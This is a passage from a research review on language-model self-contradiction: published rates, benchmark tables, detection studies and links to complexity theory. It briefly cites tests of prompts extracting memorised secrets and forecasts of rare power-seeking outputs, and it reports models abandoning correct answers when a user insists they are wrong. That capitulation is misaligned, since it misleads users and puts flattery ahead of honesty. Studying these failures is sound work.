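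0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 clean pairs. They need 459 for 99% confidence, and 2,995 to lower the bound to 0.1% at 95% confidence. A common shortcut, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect, puts the upper limit at 3/n. If the developers allow one contradiction in the sample, they need 473 pairs for the 1% bound. The exact method for such cases is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful outputs. When the sample contains no bad outputs, the interval's lower limit is zero, whatever their true rate.

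A sample without contradictions therefore can't prove that a model is free of them. If 1% of question pairs produced a contradiction, a million pairs would still produce about 10,000. The bound also holds only for the distribution that the developers sampled, and a user looking for a contradiction will choose prompts differently.

Feng and Stiller measured how much testing a sample of prompts can miss. They trained language models to memorize invented secrets and refuse to reveal them, then ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each of 48 combinations of model and secret. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those 30 combinations. If only one prompt leaks, a tester needs to sample 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even checking every prompt covers only one way of running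 the model. When they processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of the 48 combinations.

Developers can sometimes predict failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce an unwanted behaviour, such as dangerous instructions or power-seeking actions, even if the prompt has not done so yet. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. If applied to contradictions, the method could warn of rare ones but could not rule them out.

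## How often do language models contradict themselves?

Published rates of self-contradiction range from about one answer in 2,000 to more than half of the question pairs tested. The rates differ mostly because researchers counted different things. Some looked for conflicting claims inside one response, some generated the same passage twice and compared the versions, and others checked whether a model's answers to logically related questions were consistent.

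### Two versions of the same sentence

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) reported contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Each contradiction was between a sentence in ChatGPT's description of a subject and an alternative it wrote when prompted again, so someone reading the description would have seen only the original sentence. To get the alternative, a small program extracted a fact from the original sentence and blanked out its last part, as in "He was born ...". The researchers then gave ChatGPT the text up to that point and asked for a new sentence that filled the blank. In a description of the computer scientist William Freeman, the original sentence said he was born on 15 August 1955, and the new one said 1960. He was born in 1957.

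Two people judged each pair of sentences independently and then settled their disagreements. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was above 82%, which makes this one of the more reliably judged figures in the field. The share of sentences that led to a contradiction was 15.7% for GPT-4, 19.0% for Llama 2 70B and 22.9% for Vicuna 13B. A sentence counted if any of its facts led to a contradiction, and sentences contained 1.6 facts on average, so the rate per fact must be lower. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both versions were false, which suggests that the model was often guessing.

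ChatGPT could also detect most of these contradictions when it explained its reasoning first, with an F1 score of about 80%. Mündler and colleagues used it as the detector on 1,500 short factual questions. It flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 38.0% of Llama 2's. When the models could consult retrieved text, those rates were 12.7% and 21.5%. Human reviewers confirmed between 74% and 84% of the flagged cases.

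The study left contradictions between different parts of a text for future work. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure these, and the rates are far lower.

### Inside one response

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. An automated checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both passages for every error it reported. GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or roughly one in 88,000 words. The rate was 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.541 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.670 for Grok 4 and 3.447 for MiniMax-M1, one of the weakest models.

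Counting errors per story favours models that write too little, because errors grew roughly in proportion to length. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o wrote only about 1,240 words per story, while GPT-5 wrote about 9,050. When a story contradicted itself about a date or time, the two passages were on average 30% of the story's length apart, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story.

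To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional novelists found 171. If the checker performed equally well on natural errors, the true rates would be about 1.6 times the reported ones, which would still leave GPT-5 below 0.2 errors per 10,000 words. But natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The count also includes shifts of tone and abandoned plot lines, which are not logical contradictions. And since the checker compares passages in pairs, it probably misses sets of claims that conflict only when taken together.

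*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied shorter answers to 2,415 questions about images. It tested 25 models with reasoning on and off and examined only their final answers. An answer counted as contradictory if it made incompatible claims about the same thing and did not resolve the conflict.

| Model | Contradictory answers, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
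| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.23% | 0.56% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.54% | 0.27% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37% | 1.09% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83% | 1.08% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |

Reasoning lowered the contradiction rate for most models, often by more than half. But another language model, Seed-2.0-Pro, judged the answers, and human annotators agreed with only about 54% of the contradictions it flagged in a separate set of 2,500 responses. GPT-5.5's rate of 0.14% amounts to three or four answers, so differences between the best models mean little.

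Wang and colleagues built the test from questions that had provoked bad answers, especially with reasoning off. This choice also favours reasoning, and it means the rates probably overstate how often users see contradictions. One scoring rule instead favours having reasoning off. Models with reasoning off sometimes write their deliberations into the answer, and contradictions inside such passages are counted as leaked reasoning, not as self-contradictions. Kimi-K2.5 leaked reasoning in 42% of its answers with reasoning off and in under 4% with it on, so its apparent deterioration with reasoning on may come from the scoring.

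### Inside the reasoning

A chain of thought may contain conflicting claims for good reasons, since a model can try a hypothesis and then reject it. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) counts only the conflicts that a model leaves unresolved. It tested eight models on problems that ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as medical cases and detective stories. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, checked each chain step by step and marked a step if a later one contradicted it and the model never acknowledged the conflict. If the model noticed the error and corrected itself, the judge recorded backtracking instead.

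Chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer contained more unresolved contradictions than those that ended in a correct one, and the difference appeared from the first steps. In Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the contradictions peaked once, about 15–20% of the way through the chain. In GPT-5.6 Luna, they peaked three times, at about 15%, 35% and 60%.

In one detective story with four suspects, the judge counted three unresolved contradictions in a four-step chain by GPT-5.6 Luna. The model had called the actual murderer a likely suspect, then named someone else in its answer without explaining why. The trace has headings and reads like a summary of longer reasoning, so summarizing could have introduced some of the contradictions. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's work by hand but did not systematically measure its accuracy. Their comparison of right and wrong chains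 is more informative than any absolute rate from this judge, although the judge might also count more contradictions in chains that are confused in other ways.

### A question and its negation

Models contradict themselves much more often when researchers ask separate questions whose answers constrain one another. If a model answers "Madrid" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?", its answers, taken literally, are contradictory. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 such pairs from six existing benchmarks and used half of them for testing. They asked the two questions in each pair separately. The table gives the share of correctly answered original questions for which the model gave the same answer to the negated version.

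| Model | All benchmarks | Factual questions (PopQA) | Reasoning questions (SynthWorlds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 44.6% | 75.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 43.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% | 67.8% |

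Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues treat every repetition as a failure to process the negation. But people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. In that case, answering "Madrid" would not amount to claiming that Madrid is not the capital. A one-word answer doesn't show which of these happened, so these percentages are better read as an upper limit on contradictions of this kind.

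### Rules that link several statements

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested 12 models against logical rules. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The researchers gave each model an opening such as "A Golden Retriever is a" and, rather than collecting an answer, recorded the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" as the next word. They rescaled these probabilities to account for the variety of plausible next words, then treated each as the probability that the model accepts the completed statement.

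A model passes an example if its probabilities satisfy the rule better than they would if every statement had a probability of one half. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
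| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

Transitivity links three statements. If a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a Golden Retriever is a mammal. The exclusivity tests require exactly one of two rival statements to be true, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The negation test requires the same of a statement and its denial, and a model passes only if it gives one a probability above one half and the other a probability below one half.

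A failed example is less clearly a contradiction. Suppose the rule is that "dog" implies "mammal", and the two have probabilities p and q. The rule then has probability 1 − p(1 − q), and the baseline is 75%, because three of the four combinations of true and false satisfy the rule. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 the result is 64%, so the example fails. A model can fall below 75% only if q is smaller than p, and a consequence should never be less probable than the statement that implies it. But p and q are derived from the probabilities of words. People write that a Golden Retriever is a dog far more often than that it is a mammal, so a model that predicts text well should give "dog" the higher probability, and the rescaling keeps that order when both words follow the same opening. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding from the falling scores that larger models reason worse.

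Forecasting avoids this problem because the models state their probabilities. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models about logically related future events. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add to 100%, and "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since only one candidate can win.

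This measures how large an inconsistency is, which is more useful here than a count. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 51% for its opposite already break the rule, so a count would depend mainly on how much rounding the researchers tolerate. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. Consistency can therefore give an indication of accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes.

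Few studies measure contradictions among more than two answers. In the solver experiments by Salla and colleagues, around half of the question sets contained a conflict before the solver intervened, though some of these conflicts may have come from mistranslations into logic.

### What models would say and what they accept

Nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it is not a logical contradiction, since it may be raining without the speaker believing it. Such sentences are known as Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed them in 1942. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether a model's judgements about speaking and listening are consistent with each other. The study covered Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each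 with reasoning on and off.

When asked whether such sentences make sense, almost all the models ranked them below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions, as people do. The inconsistency appeared in a second experiment, which used a fictional speaker called Robin and 12 situations. The situations differed in what Robin knew, what she believed and whether she was making an assertion. The models rated how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given that she had said it.

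In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something she does not believe. For example, she might have read the inspection report on a glass walkway but still expect it to break. Most models judged that she would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when told that she had said such a sentence, many of the same models accepted this situation as a possible explanation.

Without reasoning, models accepted 2–34% of the situations in which, by their own account, Robin would not say the sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the share rose in every family, to 27–58%. The opposite mismatch, rejecting a situation in which she would say it, was rarer (0–25% without reasoning), and reasoning changed its rate by at most 11 percentage points. Only K2 36B-A4B had no mismatches of either kind, with or without reasoning.

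Zheng and colleagues compared the models' own ratings, so they needed no outside judge. However, they converted ratings from 0 to 10 into "possible" and "not possible", which may have caused some of the mismatches. For example, suppose Robin would say the sentence once in a thousand times in one situation and never in the others. A speaker's rating for that situation should be close to zero, but someone who hears the sentence should be certain that the situation holds. The conversion is less likely to explain why mismatches rose with reasoning, since it was the same in both modes.

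### Giving way to a user

A model may also drop a correct answer when a user objects. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a test in which the user replies "You are wrong!" to every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133, and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of 169. Llama 4 Scout abandoned 14 of 73 but also corrected 18 wrong answers, so its score rose. The test measures instability more than contradiction, because a model that openly withdraws its first answer no longer asserts both. However, two users who ask the same question may still get opposite answers.

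### The rates side by side

The rows below can't be meaningfully ranked against one another because the studies identified contradictions in different ways and used different denominators: 10,000 words, all answers, or deliberately difficult question pairs. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 0.14% of answers in one study and its GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases in another, but nothing suggests that the newer model is hundreds of times less consistent. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

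| Study | Models | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 13B | Two versions of a sentence disagree | 15.7%, 17.7%, 19.0%, 22.9% of sentences |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Consistency errors in a long story | 0.113, 0.305, 0.520 per 10,000 words |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Incompatible claims in one answer | Reasoning off: 0.75%, 1.18%; on: 0.14%, 0.44% |
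| Salimi and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unresolved contradictions in written reasoning | Higher in chains with wrong answers |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | Same answer to a question and its negation | 52.0%, 39.7% of originally correct cases |
| Richardson and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B | Transitivity satisfied no better than the baseline | 59.6%, 64.8%, 43.6% of examples |
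| Salla and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Answers about a case file not jointly consistent | 44–54% of question sets |
| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve models, by family | Accepting a situation in which the speaker would not say the sentence | Reasoning off: 2–34%; on: 27–58% of such situations |
| *Certainty robustness* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | Correct answer dropped after "You are wrong!" | 71%, 23%, 8% of correct answers |

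## How well do models find contradictions when asked to look?

When asked to check a short text, recent models find most of its direct contradictions, including ones they ignore when they solve a problem based on the same text. They do worse when a contradiction depends on many claims, and weaker models tend to call everything consistent. In most of these experiments, the researchers created the contradictions themselves, so they knew how many there were.

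### Tax cases with an added contradiction

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, began with 91 short descriptions of taxpayers, each with a question about how much tax someone owes. They made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately in 2017, but the added sentence has them filing jointly. Six models did two separate tasks. In the first, they had to return the tax owed, or no answer if the facts did not settle it. In the second, they only had to label the facts as sound, incomplete or contradictory.

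GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly, and the other four models reasoned step by step before answering. The figures are averages over three runs. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the right amount.

| Model | Reasons first | Original cases solved | Contradictory cases left unanswered | Contradictions found when asked | False alarms on original cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
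| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 89.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 29.7% | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 17.9% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

When solving the contradictory cases, the four reasoning models mostly calculated as if the added sentence were not there, returning the correct answer to the original case 63–76% of the time. When Sadowski and Chudziak instead deleted a needed number, such as an income, these models almost never returned the original answer. The models may have carried on despite contradictions because they could still calculate with one of the two conflicting values, which they could not do when a number was missing. Sadowski and Chudziak recorded only final answers, so the models may have noticed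 some conflicts and chosen one of the values.

A model's skill at solving the cases is a poor predictor of its skill at finding contradictions. GPT-5 mini solved more than five times as many cases as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both found 77.2% of the contradictions. The four reasoning models found 79% on average and the other two 73%, but two models are too few to attribute the difference to reasoning, and the six differ in many other ways. The models that answered directly may also have scored low on the original cases partly because they had to reply with a single number, which left no room for arithmetic.

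The overall detection rates understate how well the models find strict contradictions. The reasoning models found 95–97% of conflicts about joint or separate filing and 78–83% of those about marital status, but only 30–59% of those about dependants. A text in the last group might say that someone has a child but no dependants. Both can be true under tax law, where a child counts as a dependant only if it meets tests of age, residency and support, so some of the apparent misses are correct answers.

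The models judged completeness poorly. They labelled 80% of the original cases incomplete, usually because the text left out something a strict reader could demand. Their contradiction label was much more reliable, and Sadowski and Chudziak used it as a filter, withholding the answer whenever a model labelled a case contradictory. With the filter, the six models left 71–83% of contradictory cases unanswered, and accuracy on the original cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

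### Contradictions that take several steps

A reader can find the tax contradictions by comparing two sentences. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) used contradictions that appear only when all four claims are combined: X is true, X implies Y, Y implies Z, and Z is false. They hid these contradictions in a chain of five rules, added irrelevant rules, and asked whether the last statement in the chain was true. The expected answer was "Indeterminate".

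Six of the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer almost immediately, never gave that answer, and the seventh gave it in 0.3% of trials. The nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials. All sixteen models have openly available weights and are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Most of the scores come from 40 trials each, so the 95% confidence interval around 72.5% is wide, from 57% to 84%.

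These scores are weak evidence about detection, because the prompt did not include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when the premises conflict. The correct answer to every consistent puzzle was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% on those and 0% on the contradictions. The instruction-tuned models scored close to this. The study also varied the length of the chain only in consistent puzzles, so it does not measure how detection changes with the length of a contradictory chain. On the consistent puzzles, most models stayed at or near 100% up to 64 steps, and the weakest fell to 70% at 128.

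Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They built contradictions from two-option clauses, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The clauses form a cycle of implications that passes through a statement and its denial. In the basic construction, every clause is part of the contradiction. The table covers four of the seven models tested and gives the share of inconsistent sets each one recognized. Each figure comes from 10 sets, each worded in six ways.

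| Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4-reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 41.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 56.7% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 76.7% |

Llama, the only one of the four without reasoning training, called 88.3% of the inconsistent sets consistent, so its correct verdicts on consistent sets are weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. For one type of consistent set with 100 clauses, it gave the right verdict every time but produced a valid assignment of truth values for only 1.7% of the sets.

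The three reasoning models clearly do worse on larger sets, but it is less clear why, because a larger set makes both the text and the contradiction longer. Es-sebbani and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding 25 irrelevant clauses to sets of 75, and found no significant difference for contradictions. They also marked an answer wrong if the model ran out of space before finishing it, so some failures are unfinished searches. Accuracy across all their puzzles dropped by about 25 percentage points when another language model rewrote the clauses as short detective, spy or heist stories.

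### The hardest random puzzles

Two studies gave models random sets of three-option clauses. Some sets were near the ratio of clauses to statements at which it is hardest to predict whether a set is consistent.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents sets of logical clauses as puzzles about ordering food. A diner is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The model had to find an order that satisfies every diner or report that none exists. With at most 10 dishes, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, did better in the hard region than the others did on easy puzzles, and it was nearly perfect on two-option and Horn clauses.

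R1's written reasoning contained a recognizable search, in which it assumed values, followed their consequences and backtracked. Its errors were often bookkeeping mistakes, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses or continuing to use a value it had already withdrawn. It also declared a set inconsistent before exploring every branch.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger sets. With 75 statements, most models kept answering "consistent" at ratios where almost every set is inconsistent, and their accuracy there fell towards zero. GPT-5 and o1 were the clear exceptions.

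To remove the reward for a default answer, Zhang and colleagues paired each inconsistent set with a nearly identical consistent one, made by a small edit such as negating one option. A model gets credit only if it judges both sets correctly. Always answering "consistent" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% on this measure, and guessing at random scores 25%.

GPT-5 judged 79% of the pairs correctly at 25 statements. At 50 statements it judged 35% correctly, but that figure is rough because only about a fifth of those runs finished before the time limit. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 20% with 25 or more statements. With two-option clauses, GPT-5 scored close to its best up to 50 statements, the largest size tested, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely beyond 10.

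The form of the puzzle affected scores a lot even when the logic did not change. Zhang and colleagues translated the same pairs into questions about whether a given number of points in a network can touch every line. For puzzles with 25 statements, GPT-5's score fell from 79% to about 27%. A model with a general method for such problems should have a smaller drop, although the translation also makes the problem longer.

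GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models have overtaken it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 solved at least 90% of the formal versions of Zeevi and colleagues' laboratory puzzles. The constraints in those puzzles are parity claims, so the result does not show how well the newer models would do on three-option clauses.

### Grammar and difficulty

Madusanka and colleagues tested whether consistency is harder to judge in fragments of English whose worst cases are harder. For each of five fragments, they trained a copy of T5-large, a model with about 700 million parameters, on 120,000 sets of sentences from the region where about half the sets are consistent. They trained another copy on 600,000 examples from all five fragments together. Guessing would score 50%.

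| Grammar | Trained on this fragment only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some" and "no" with nouns | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Relative clauses added | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Transitive verbs added | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Transitive verbs inside relative clauses | 75.1% | 83.3% |
| Pronouns that refer back | 70.1% | 82.2% |

The values in the first column fall as the complexity class gets harder. The second column has the same order, but the gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks from 18 percentage points to less than 5, so much of the original gap came from how the model was trained. The harder fragments also have longer sentences. The third and fourth rows are in the same complexity class but differ by more than four points in the first column.

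Accuracy fell in every fragment when the test sets used more nouns and verbs than the training sets. In the simplest fragment it dropped to 71–75%, which suggests the model had learned patterns specific to the problem sizes it had seen. Madusanka and colleagues also tested three chat models on smaller puzzles without training them on the task first. GPT-4 did moderately better than guessing, but ChatGPT and Llama 2 did not. All these models are now several generations old.

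### Long documents

The standard test for finding contradictions in whole documents is still ContraDoc, a 2023 dataset of human-checked documents that contradict themselves. GPT-4 did best of the four models tested, but it was unreliable when a contradiction depended on nuance or context. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses ContraDoc documents to test whether a model can tell that a text contradicts itself.

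A newer dataset, *LegalWiz* (2025), contains synthetic legal documents with contradictions inside one document or between two. Human annotators agreed on 96% of the cases within a document and 95% of those between documents, so the contradictions are clear to people who look at the right passages. The detection system first selects pairs of sentences, then passes them to a small model trained to recognize contradiction, and sends the suspicious or uncertain pairs to a larger model. This avoids checking every combination of sentences, but it can miss a contradiction that only appears when three sentences are read together.

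In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues' checker found 55% of planted errors. This is the best recent detection rate for long texts, but it is well below the rates for tax cases. The two studies used different models and different kinds of error, so text length may not fully explain the gap.

### Their own text and other people's

Models correct errors less often in text presented as their own than in text from a user. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Its "blind spot" rate measures how often a model misses errors in its own output that it has the knowledge to catch. The rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

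The error is identical whether it appears in a user's message or in the model's own answer, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap. The model's role is different, however. It can correct a user's error in its reply, but it has to interrupt its own answer to correct an error there. On one set of mathematics problems, the model produced 179.5% more phrases that signal a correction when the error came from outside than when it was in the model's own answer.

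According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduces the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%. The models can evidently recognize many of these errors but do not look for them unprompted. The tax experiment shows the same pattern, with a separate request to check the facts instead of "Wait".

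In these experiments, the errors presented as the model's own were planted, and they were mistakes in general rather than contradictions specifically, so the gap may be a different size for contradictions. Mündler and colleagues' results suggest that it is small when a model is asked to look, because ChatGPT detected most of the contradictions between its own sentences when it had to explain its reasoning first. But they did not also present the same sentences to it as someone else's work, so their study does not compare the two directly.

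### Why agreement between samples is not enough

A common way to make a model's answers more reliable, called *self-consistency*, is to ask the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. This method only compares answers to the same question, so it does not test whether different claims contradict each other.

Voting can even create a contradiction. Suppose a model describes the arrival of three guests in three separate samples, as Ann, Ben, Carl, then as Ben, Carl, Ann, and then as Carl, Ann, Ben. Each sample is consistent. Two of the three put Ann before Ben, two put Ben before Carl, and two put Carl before Ann, so a majority vote on each pair produces a cycle. (Voting theorists know this as Condorcet's paradox.)

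Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Such errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and four representative error-detection methods all do poorly on them.

Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times. If n of the eight answers are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular answer a, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random coincide is

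C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With five wrong answers, three "12" and two "15", this is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. Averaged over questions, C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions the model had trouble with both with and without reasoning. C rose in all nine cases with enough data.

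Voting did not become less useful overall. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. But when a reasoning model makes a mistake, its other samples are more likely to repeat it, so disagreement is less likely to expose the error.

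Sadowski and Chudziak tested disagreement as a detector of contradictions by flagging a tax case whenever a reasoning model's three solutions differed. This caught 11–35% of the contradictions and raised more false alarms than asking the same models to check the facts, which caught 75–83%. Several of the models ran at temperature zero, which suppresses random variation, so more varied samples might have caught more. But the method would still miss a contradiction if a model ignored the same inserted sentence in every sample, because its answers would agree.

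## Do the measured failures match what the theory predicts?

Most of the measured failures do not match what the theory predicts. Most recorded self-contradictions involve two claims, and a transformer's limited depth does not stop it from comparing two claims. For contradictions that depend on long chains, the measurements are consistent with a depth limit, but they are equally consistent with the network never having learned the task.

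If limited depth caused the failures, models that answer in one pass should make more errors as the chain of claims behind a contradiction gets longer. They should also make more errors on claim types in higher complexity classes, and the fewest on plain denials. Writing out the reasoning should help most with the types in the higher classes. Filler tokens should be a poor substitute for written reasoning, because they add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

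### Chain length and claim type

The best evidence that errors grow with chain length comes from small networks trained on one task. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million series of shuffles of five objects and recorded the longest series that each network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, the results fitted

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n the number of shuffles. By this formula, six layers can follow about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310, and each doubling costs about five layers. Width helped much less. At six layers, lengthening the vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers raised the fitted limit only from about 9 shuffles to 30. This is how a depth limit should look. But if the formula holds for deeper networks, 32 layers are enough for about 1,000 shuffles and 80 layers for about a million, so large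 models should have depth to spare.

The data on language models that judge consistency are much weaker. The reasoning models that Es-sebbani and colleagues tested did worse on larger contradictions, but they write before they answer, so the one-pass bound does not apply to them. The models that Islam and colleagues tested answered almost immediately, but they got longer chains only in consistent puzzles, so those results are not evidence for or against a limit. A proper test would lengthen the contradiction while keeping the text length fixed, and make the model answer immediately.

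The measured failures partly support the ranking by complexity class. In tests by Madusanka and colleagues, models' scores on fragments of English follow the order of the classes, although much of the spread came from how the model was trained. DeepSeek-R1 did better on two-option and Horn clauses than on general ones. This matches the theory for models that reason in writing, where the important boundary is between P and NP, but R1's bookkeeping mistakes are unrelated to complexity classes.

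The ranking does not hold for the easiest tasks. The models that checked tax cases for conflicts between two statements had higher error rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had on formal parity puzzles with 24 constraints. Complexity class alone would predict the opposite order, although this is not a controlled comparison because the models and tasks differ.

### Reasoning and filler

Written reasoning clearly helps with long series of shuffles, where models without it fall to chance. Most models also contradicted themselves less often in short answers about images when they reasoned first, although the theory gives no reason to expect a benefit there, since a single pass has enough depth to compare two claims. A model that works out its answer before writing it may be more likely to stick to one version. None of the studies described so far tested whether reasoning helps most on the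 harder types, which would require measuring the gain on several types with the same model and the same length of text.

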